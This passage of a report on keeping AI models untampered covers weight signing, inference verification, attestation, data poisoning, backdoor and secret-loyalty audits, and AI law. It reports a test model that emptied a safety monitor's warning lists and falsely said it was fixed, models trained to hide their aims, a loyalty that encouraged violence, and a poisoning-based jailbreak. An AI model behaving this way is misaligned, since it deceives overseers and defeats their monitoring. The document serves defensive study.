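| Configuration | 4be1... | 4be1... |
| Weights, part 1 | a07c... | a07c... |
| Weights, part 2 | 93d5... | e61f... |
| Weights, part 3 | 1f28... | 1f28... |

The hash of part 2 does not match the one in the manifest, so the server does not load the model. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, the manifest's signature is no longer valid.

The attacker could instead sign a new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the server also has to check whose it is. IBM instructs users of its Granite models to name the signer they expect, an IBM email address.

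In a subtler attack, someone restores an old version of the whole model, such as one with a known weakness, together with its genuine signature. Every check above would pass. To prevent this, the server needs a setting that specifies which manifest the company approved for the current release, and the company can put that setting through the same review as code.

If the server checks a file and then reads it again to load it, someone could replace the file in between, so it is safer to hash the data as it goes into memory. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a public catalogue, when a company deploys it, and when developers use it as the starting point for another model.

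### Who signs, and what a signature misses

The chip company NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. According to OpenSSF, Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and data, has tested a system that automatically signs each model during upload. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says NGC and Kaggle are both adopting it.

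These publishers sign a model only once it is uploaded, so if someone alters a checkpoint between the end of training and the upload, the publisher will sign the altered version. Maruseac recommends signing a model when it is trained. Automatic signing is convenient, but an attacker who logs in to an author's account and uploads a model would also get a valid signature.

Like a provenance record, a signature does not show that a model is safe, so a model that learned a harmful behaviour before it was signed will still pass every check in the example. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), users must first decide whether to trust the signer, and can trust that signer less in future if a signed claim proves false.

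Signatures also miss changes made after the weights are loaded. An attacker who controls the server may be able to overwrite some of the weights in the chips' memory while the files on disk still match their signatures. The attacker could also change the serving software so that it sends certain questions to another model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the served model with reference hashes, and suggest doing so through a hardware-protected channel. One reason to prefer such a channel is that the attacker could otherwise make the server report the expected hash.

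### Why identical weights can give different answers

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Inference verification tests whether an answer came from particular weights, run in the intended way. It can also find accidental faults. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

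The obvious test is to give the served model and a trusted copy of the approved model the same question and compare the answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but the trusted copy can use the same seed to get the same random numbers. Even then, rounding may make the answers differ.

Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they add a very large number of values in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many users' requests the server is processing together.

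The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one question through the same model 1,000 times, always picking the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers.

### Re-running a sample with a tolerance

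Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by not letting the trusted copy write its own answer. Their method, Token-DiFR, gives the copy the question and the server's whole answer, and asks at each position which token the copy would have chosen next. Many servers choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise, and taking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

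In this invented example, the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, is 1. The verifier uses the same seed as the server, so it gets the same noise. It then measures how far the server's token scores below the verifier's top-scoring token.

| Next word | Verifier's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 6.20 | 1.11 | 7.31 |
| slept | 5.90 | 1.40 | 7.30 |
| flew | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

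If the server returned "sat", the gap is zero. If it returned "slept", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "flew", the gap is 5.21, which suggests different weights, a different prompt or an altered answer.

A single odd token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues measured the gaps the correct model produced on different GPUs and with the work divided among chips in different ways. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

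They then tested altered set-ups, allowing a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the best conditions, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting that only the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits was harder, typically taking 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, which had 30 billion weights, the basic method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. It could reliably detect the change when the verifier and the server had the same hardware and software. A wider tolerance prevents false alarms on unfamiliar machines but also hides more real changes.

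The check adds no work for the server, but the provider has to share the seed and its method of choosing tokens. The verifier needs a copy of the weights and has to run each sampled answer through the model once. Models process text three to five times as fast as they generate it, so a company that checked 1% of its answers would add well under 1% to its computing bill.

Other methods compare the model's internal calculations. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports overheads of 0.97% of one pass through the model for the server and 0.12% for the verifier, which does not have to re-run the whole model. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could produce any text, run the approved model over it, and submit matching calculations. These methods should therefore be combined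 with a check on how the server selected its output tokens.

### How many answers to check

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could use such a test. A gateway between the model servers and the users logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code. An isolated server re-runs a random sample, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

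The system depends on an attacker being unable to control the log, the verification server, or the choice of answers to check. That choice must also be unpredictable.

Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to catch a thief who controls a model server and hides stolen weights in the wording of ordinary answers. For a one-terabyte model, they estimate it would extend the theft from about a day to more than 200 days, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. But about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If these tokens occur independently, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one, so the company would have to combine evidence from many tokens before raising an alarm.

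If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, regardless of the company's traffic. Random checks are therefore an efficient way to find a swapped model or a faulty server, which would affect a large share of answers.

A hidden behaviour is much harder to find. If an attacker edits the weights so that the model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, most of its answers may stay the same. When one answer in a million is affected, the verifier has to check about 3 million to have the same 95% chance of catching one. The studies above tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how often a verifier would catch a deliberately narrow edit. Companies could improve their chances by checking more of the answers that matter most, such as code written for their own security systems.

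### Recording enough to compare exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that much of the apparent randomness comes from missing records. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, got identical results down to the last bit by holding five things constant:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the server uses
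- the way the work is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The contents of the other requests made no difference, except with some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order the chip finished them.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. In one test of part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could check enough samples for strong statistical confidence.

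Exact comparison has no error tolerance for an attacker to exploit, and it can detect unreported changes to the serving software as well as the weights. It suits a company checking its own servers, because the company can record all five conditions. An outside verifier would have to get these records from the provider. The experiments covered only inference on NVIDIA chips. Training uses more operations whose order can vary, so this result does not make training runs repeatable.

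### What outsiders can test

Many companies sell access to models whose weights are public, and a dishonest provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Customers see only the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this substitution by scoring each answer by how surprising it would be from the advertised model.

Honest providers use different settings, which makes a substitute model harder to detect. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look odd at that temperature.

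The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. To measure detection, they mixed in real answers from other models. With 200 requests, the test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10% substitution in answers of ordinary length and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This failure is more relevant to tampering than the others because a slightly altered model could be at least as hard to distinguish from the original.

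How well a test works also depends on the questions. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a 4-bit copy of a small model showed detectable signs in 42% of answers to a prompt with many possible replies, but in only 6% of answers to a more predictable prompt, close to the false-alarm rate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise special test questions and send them to the genuine model.

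Customers can't use any of these tests on a model whose weights are secret, because they have no copy to compare it with. One alternative is a cryptographic proof that the provider did the calculation correctly, which customers can check without seeing the weights. Making these proofs has taken a lot of computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to make a proof as the model took to read the text.

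Song reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. For a very small model, a proof took about seven and a half minutes to make on a GPU and about a hundredth of a second to check. The proof also covers the hidden system prompt. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a provider who saves money with a cheaper model, but it is far too loose to catch someone who changes a few words. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

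### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic can check its own models because it has the weights. It was concerned that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. It set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for a prototype from its research project on such checks, which it first called "provable inference".

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. The prototype runs on the production inference systems that serve real users and checks that the outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company now calls the work "inference verification", because it believes there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

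While developing the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. These signatures can show that the tokens haven't changed since signing, but not which weights produced them. The signing has caught what Anthropic calls "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

This is encouraging, since a system that detects a rare accident might also detect an attack. But Anthropic did not explain what the glitch was or how the prototype works, and it gave no figures for cost, detection or false alarms. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of both *DiFR* and the study of weight theft, so the company knows those methods well, but it may have chosen another. A more informative test would be to plant a slightly altered checkpoint on a few servers, as Datadog's testers did with code, and see how long staff take to notice.

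In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes signing every answer to tie it to a model version and its training data. Customers could check the signature themselves, which they cannot do with Anthropic's internal system.

### Asking the chip

Hardware attestation gets its evidence from the machine that runs the model. Some chips contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed and that the server's owner cannot read. The process usually works as follows:

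1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights.
2. A verifier sends the machine a random number, so that it cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

A company can encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines whose chips attest that the approved software is running. These chips usually also isolate the memory they use, so even a server administrator cannot easily read or change the weights there.

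The verifier now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's administrators. According to Song, this means trusting that the manufacturer keeps its master keys safe, that the chip's built-in software has no serious faults, and that the chip does not leak secrets through side effects such as timing. The method also works only on chips with this feature. Song says this excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which some AI companies use instead of GPUs.

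As with approved prompts, changing the list of approved hashes should require more than one person. If the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker edit the weights later, a statement based on hashes taken at start-up will still look correct.

Protected hardware can also make re-running possible when the weights are secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a customer re-runs parts of the provider's calculation inside protected hardware. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the recorded data, and a tolerance allows for rounding. In February Anthropic considered studying whether it could use protected hardware throughout a model's development, but did not take up the project.

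### Which check catches which change

Checking the weights won't reveal a changed system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. If the verifier re-runs the model with the logged prompt, it will reproduce the altered answer and find nothing wrong. It has to use the approved prompt, which may differ from the one in use, as Grok's published prompts showed. It also has to check the text the user received, since someone could have changed it after the model produced it.

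| Change | Signature check before loading | Re-running a sample | Hardware attestation | Signed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a weight file | Catches it, if the server checks the signer and the approved version | Catches it if enough of the sampled answers change | Catches it if the statement includes a hash of the weights | Miss it |
| Someone edits the weights in memory | Misses it | Catches it if enough of the sampled answers change | May prevent it by isolating the memory, but a statement from start-up will not reveal it | Miss it |
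| Someone changes the system prompt | Misses it, unless the prompt is one of the signed files | Catches it if the verifier uses the approved prompt and the answers change | Catches it only if the statement covers the prompt | Miss it |
| Someone alters the answer on its way to the user | Misses it | Catches it if the sample includes the altered answer and the change is large enough | Misses it if the change happens outside the protected hardware | Catch it if the change comes after signing |

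## Examining a finished model for hidden changes

A served model can match its approved checkpoint exactly and still contain a hidden behaviour, if someone planted it before approval. Finding it requires examining the model itself. *AI Integrity*, the 2026 report by Banerjee and Aarne, argues that companies should examine their models in addition to controlling their code, data and storage. Several experiments since 2025 give an idea of how well this works.

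### Sabotage and subversion

The report distinguishes between attackers who want to sabotage a model, making it less capable or less reliable, for example, and those who want to subvert it so that it serves someone else's interests. Ordinary performance tests would probably reveal a sabotaged coding assistant, because it would make more mistakes for everybody. A subverted one might write good code for most customers but leave security holes in one government's software.

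Subversion comes in three forms, and some are harder to detect than others. Systematic political bias is the easiest, because a biased model slants its answers whenever politics comes up. Testers can find it by asking enough political questions, and companies and governments already run such tests. But a slant does not prove that anyone planted it, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

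A backdoor is harder to find. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a phrase or signs that the model is working on government code. A tester who never supplies the trigger sees only normal behaviour. Researchers have built many backdoored models, and Banerjee and Aarne also cite a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. The evidence comes from an account that Pliny co-wrote.

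The hardest form is a secret loyalty that needs no trigger. A model with this loyalty would look for chances to help a hidden beneficiary in any situation, choose its own methods and conceal its actions. Nobody has demonstrated this. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for it, but might soon acquire them. The fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 created in July 2026 suggest models are getting closer, although Mythos 5 was pursuing a test task and had no hidden beneficiary.

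*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any undisclosed loyalty that someone deliberately built into a model, including one with a narrow trigger. Experiments on secret loyalties so far have used narrow triggers.

### The argument for examining the model

Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Records and access controls can fail. At ByteDance the alleged sabotage went untraced for months, and executives can often override controls.
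2. Some attackers never touch the company's systems. They publish harmful text and wait for the company to collect it.
3. Poisoned data leaves no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to question.
4. Data filters will miss some of the poison.
5. A change that gets past all these controls is still present in the model, so someone should look for it there.

There is good evidence that data filters miss poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a language model screening the training data failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared anywhere in the data. The trained model learned both by generalising from examples that looked innocent.

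The last step, examining the finished model, is weaker because it is useful only if the examiners can find what everyone else missed. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that examiners can do this by questioning the model, but they are more hopeful about methods for inspecting its internals.

### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence on poisoned data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and put 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

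The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If this pattern holds, an attacker needs the same number of documents as datasets grow, while the defender has more text to search.

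The result has limits. The researchers chose to test gibberish output, a simple behaviour, because it is easy to measure. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant. In a separate test with another simple backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the dataset first.

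Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 287 million poisoned tokens could beat a very accurate filter, but this is for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times the size of the largest one tested. The estimate also assumes documents of 1,150 tokens. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680, which would raise it to 420 million. That is still only 0.00042% of the training text, so the jump in model size makes the estimate much more doubtful than the document length does.

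### Searching models with planted changes

To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a change in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams discovered the aim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* reports that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed.

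This is suggestive, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own audit procedure on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company's work (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). One of the saboteurs, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results. He identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

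The automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but its summaries and average scores obscured that evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which looks harmless. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores. He had an easier task than a real auditor might, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

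Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods, and trained all of them not to confess. One behaviour was a kind of loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58% without access to the target's internal workings. Tools that examined those workings were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent perform slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool adjusted a model's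 internal activity to make it more honest, but the model often confessed to faults it did not have, which misled the agent.

### Looking for a hidden beneficiary

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models with a secret loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. The three main models did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

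Auditors who had no access to the weights or data then questioned these models and four variants. When the auditors did not know the politician's name, none of the 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty, even though some auditors knew which circumstances triggered it. When they did know the name, up to 17% of one model's answers to direct questions revealed the loyalty, compared with at most about 3% for variants trained with a larger share of harmless data.

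This failure may be partly because the loyalty often did not appear in realistic conversations, even when the auditor knew everything about it. Such a loyalty is hard to find but also less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable.

Because knowing the beneficiary's name helps, auditors could try a list of likely beneficiaries. In a follow-up essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and AI company leaders, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders. He considers this limited number of candidates an advantage over searching for accidental misalignment, which could take any form.

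The auditor also has to guess the circumstances. With 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, a search takes 50,000 conversations for 25 names and 4 million for 2,000 names. Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search too expensive. At an assumed $1 per conversation, a large AI company could afford either search, but most outside auditors could not afford the larger one. Either search would fail if the list left out the right circumstance. Auditors also need to test the names of similar people for comparison, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look loyal when the questions are extreme enough.

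### Weights, training data or only answers

The table sets out what auditors could use in each experiment.

| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weights and training data | Three teams found the hidden aim |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Answers only | One team failed |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Answers and written reasoning | The researcher identified all five models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Answers only | 35.5% success with ordinary conversation, 58% with the best tool |
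| Sheshadri and colleagues | Answers and internal activity | Some improvement on easy models, none on average on harder ones |
| Lamerton and Roger | Answers only | No detection unless auditors knew the beneficiary |
| Lamerton and Roger | Training data | A screening model found poisoned examples |

Access to a model's internal workings therefore doesn't guarantee that an examiner will find hidden changes. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' test often misread its tools' output, and human specialists might use the tools better. Some of the "answers only" tools also require more control over the model than an ordinary customer has. The best one makes the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a company may not allow.

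The case for giving auditors the training data is stronger, but this approach also has limits. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the three top-rated conversations was.

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single real flag is enough to start an investigation. But at a rate of two false flags per 97 or so clean conversations, a dataset of a million would produce around 20,000 false flags. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, poison made up roughly 1 part in 600,000 of the training text, so a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have contained none. Finding it would require screening the whole dataset, and Phantom Transfer shows that even this can fail.

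### What a clean audit means

A clean audit shows that particular people, using particular tools and access, found no hidden change in the time they had, but there may still be one. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the same audit finds the kinds of changes people fear when they are present.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model contains a hidden change, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. The chance that the change is there despite a clean result is:

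| Share of hidden changes the audit finds | Chance of a hidden change after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 58% | 0.42% |
| 22% | 0.78% |
| 0% | 1% |

The 58% is the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool, and the 22% is the average across all tools for the type of model that was hardest to audit. An audit that performed no better than this would barely reduce the risk. When auditors who did not know the beneficiary questioned the model with the narrow loyalty, their results were close to the bottom row.

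These rates may not carry over to real attacks. Researchers usually plant a change with brief extra training, which can leave clearer traces than an attack spread through the whole training process. A capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it ended. But a company can run an audit many times and combine the results, which should find more than a single attempt.

A clean audit is good evidence against conspicuous problems, such as broad political bias or open sabotage, but weak evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also want companies to restrict and monitor models in use as if they might be compromised. The monitors need protection too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

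### Keeping checkpoints for later

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping signed checkpoints with records of their data, settings and test results, and running automated audits on each. If someone discovers a hidden behaviour a year later, investigators could test the old checkpoints to find out when it began. With 100 checkpoints, they would need about seven tests if they started with the middle one and kept halving the range. This assumes that the behaviour remained once it appeared, which may not hold because clean training can weaken a backdoor.

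The objection about storage costs applies only to saving the model after every training step. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, which would cost $4 million a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Keeping 100 checkpoints would cost $4,000 a month.

In Anthropic's blind test, a researcher judged five models in two hours. At that pace, testing 100 checkpoints would take 40 hours of staff time, on top of the automated test conversations. Each checkpoint is also another file that a thief could steal. A reasonable compromise is to keep a checkpoint from the end of each training stage and a few from within the longest one, and to audit the rest only if something looks wrong.

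Auditors should not rely on an early checkpoint passing its tests. In the 250-document experiments, the backdoor had almost no effect during roughly the first half of training, even though the training data included poisoned documents from the start.

Old checkpoints also let auditors look for changes without knowing the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes several methods that compare a model before and after further training. One of them, Watch the Weights, finds the main directions in which the training changed the weights, then flags inputs that push the model's internal activity unusually far in those directions. Researchers have tested these methods on different kinds of change and with different measures, so their success rates aren't comparable. The methods also need a clean earlier version, which may not exist if the original training text was poisoned.

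### Government-led tests

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise regular attempts to compromise AI companies. Their model is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a team from the National Security Agency attacked military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

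In the AI version, intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models. The security firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then repeat the exercise with less of both, to show how much protection is enough. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

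Attacking a real training run could ruin a model worth many millions of dollars, so the firms would work on separate test systems. Banerjee and Aarne admit that these may not be realistic enough. They also don't know how to test the poisoning of public text, because its effects have to last through every later stage of training. Attacking a small copy of the training process would cost less, but the results might not apply to the full-sized one.

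Secrecy is another problem. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results to avoid helping attackers, and share anonymized lessons with the companies taking part. Customers and the public would then have to trust the government's word. Banerjee's list of possible beneficiaries includes senior officials in the US and allied governments, and a classified test run by their agencies would not reassure anyone worried about those officials.

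A smaller programme could begin sooner. An independent body could plant changes in copies of a company's model, mix them with untouched copies, and ask the company's auditors to tell them apart. It could publish how many changes of each kind the auditors found and how many untouched copies they wrongly flagged, without revealing how it made the changes. Customers would then know how reliable a clean audit from that company was. The company would have to give the body access to its weights or let it work on the company's machines.

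## What the law requires in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union all require the largest AI developers to protect their models from insiders, or at least to explain how they do so. The laws mostly let companies decide how to record changes and who reviews them. Their incident-reporting rules fit the theft of model weights better than tampering with them. A company could discover that an employee had altered its model and have no duty to tell either US state.

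### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

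The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers tampering as well as theft, but it applies only to weights, not to changes in the system prompt, training data or serving software.

SB 53 also does not define "unreleased". The word could mean weights that outsiders cannot download, which would include those of most commercial chatbots. It could also mean the weights of models not yet launched, which is how Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) paraphrases the same clause in New York's law. On that second reading, the clause stops applying when a model launches, which is when tampering starts to affect the public.

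Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

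Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

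Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no harm, and it covers deception by a model, not by an employee. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This rule gives no early warning of altered weights, because altering them counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone.

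SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors see its reports every quarter, but the company need not show a report to an officer accused in it. This exception covers complaints about the chief executive, a case that Anthropic's own policy leaves open.

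California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, including when a company breaks its own framework. But the law sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

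### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's clause on weights and its four kinds of incident almost word for word. The main difference is a shorter reporting deadline. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

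When New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, lawmakers removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit, protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027.

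DIGIT, the new state office that runs the RAISE Act, can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require reports of harmless tampering without a new law. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them. Lawyers at Cooley wrote that California's SB 53 and New York's AI law would stand until Congress or the courts acted. In November 2026 Infobae still described SB 53 as in force, and New York was preparing to enforce its law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

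### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including through adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives the details. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show this another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

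The code goes further on insiders than either state law. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models, so an AI agent can count as an insider. METR's summary lists encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them. The code also calls for background checks on people who could get access to the weights, regular audits of who has access, and checks of training data for tampering. Neither state law mentions tampering with training data.

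However, a model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but less sense for tampering, because a weaker model may still have millions of users.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission (2025). Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

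The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than either state could seek for one violation.

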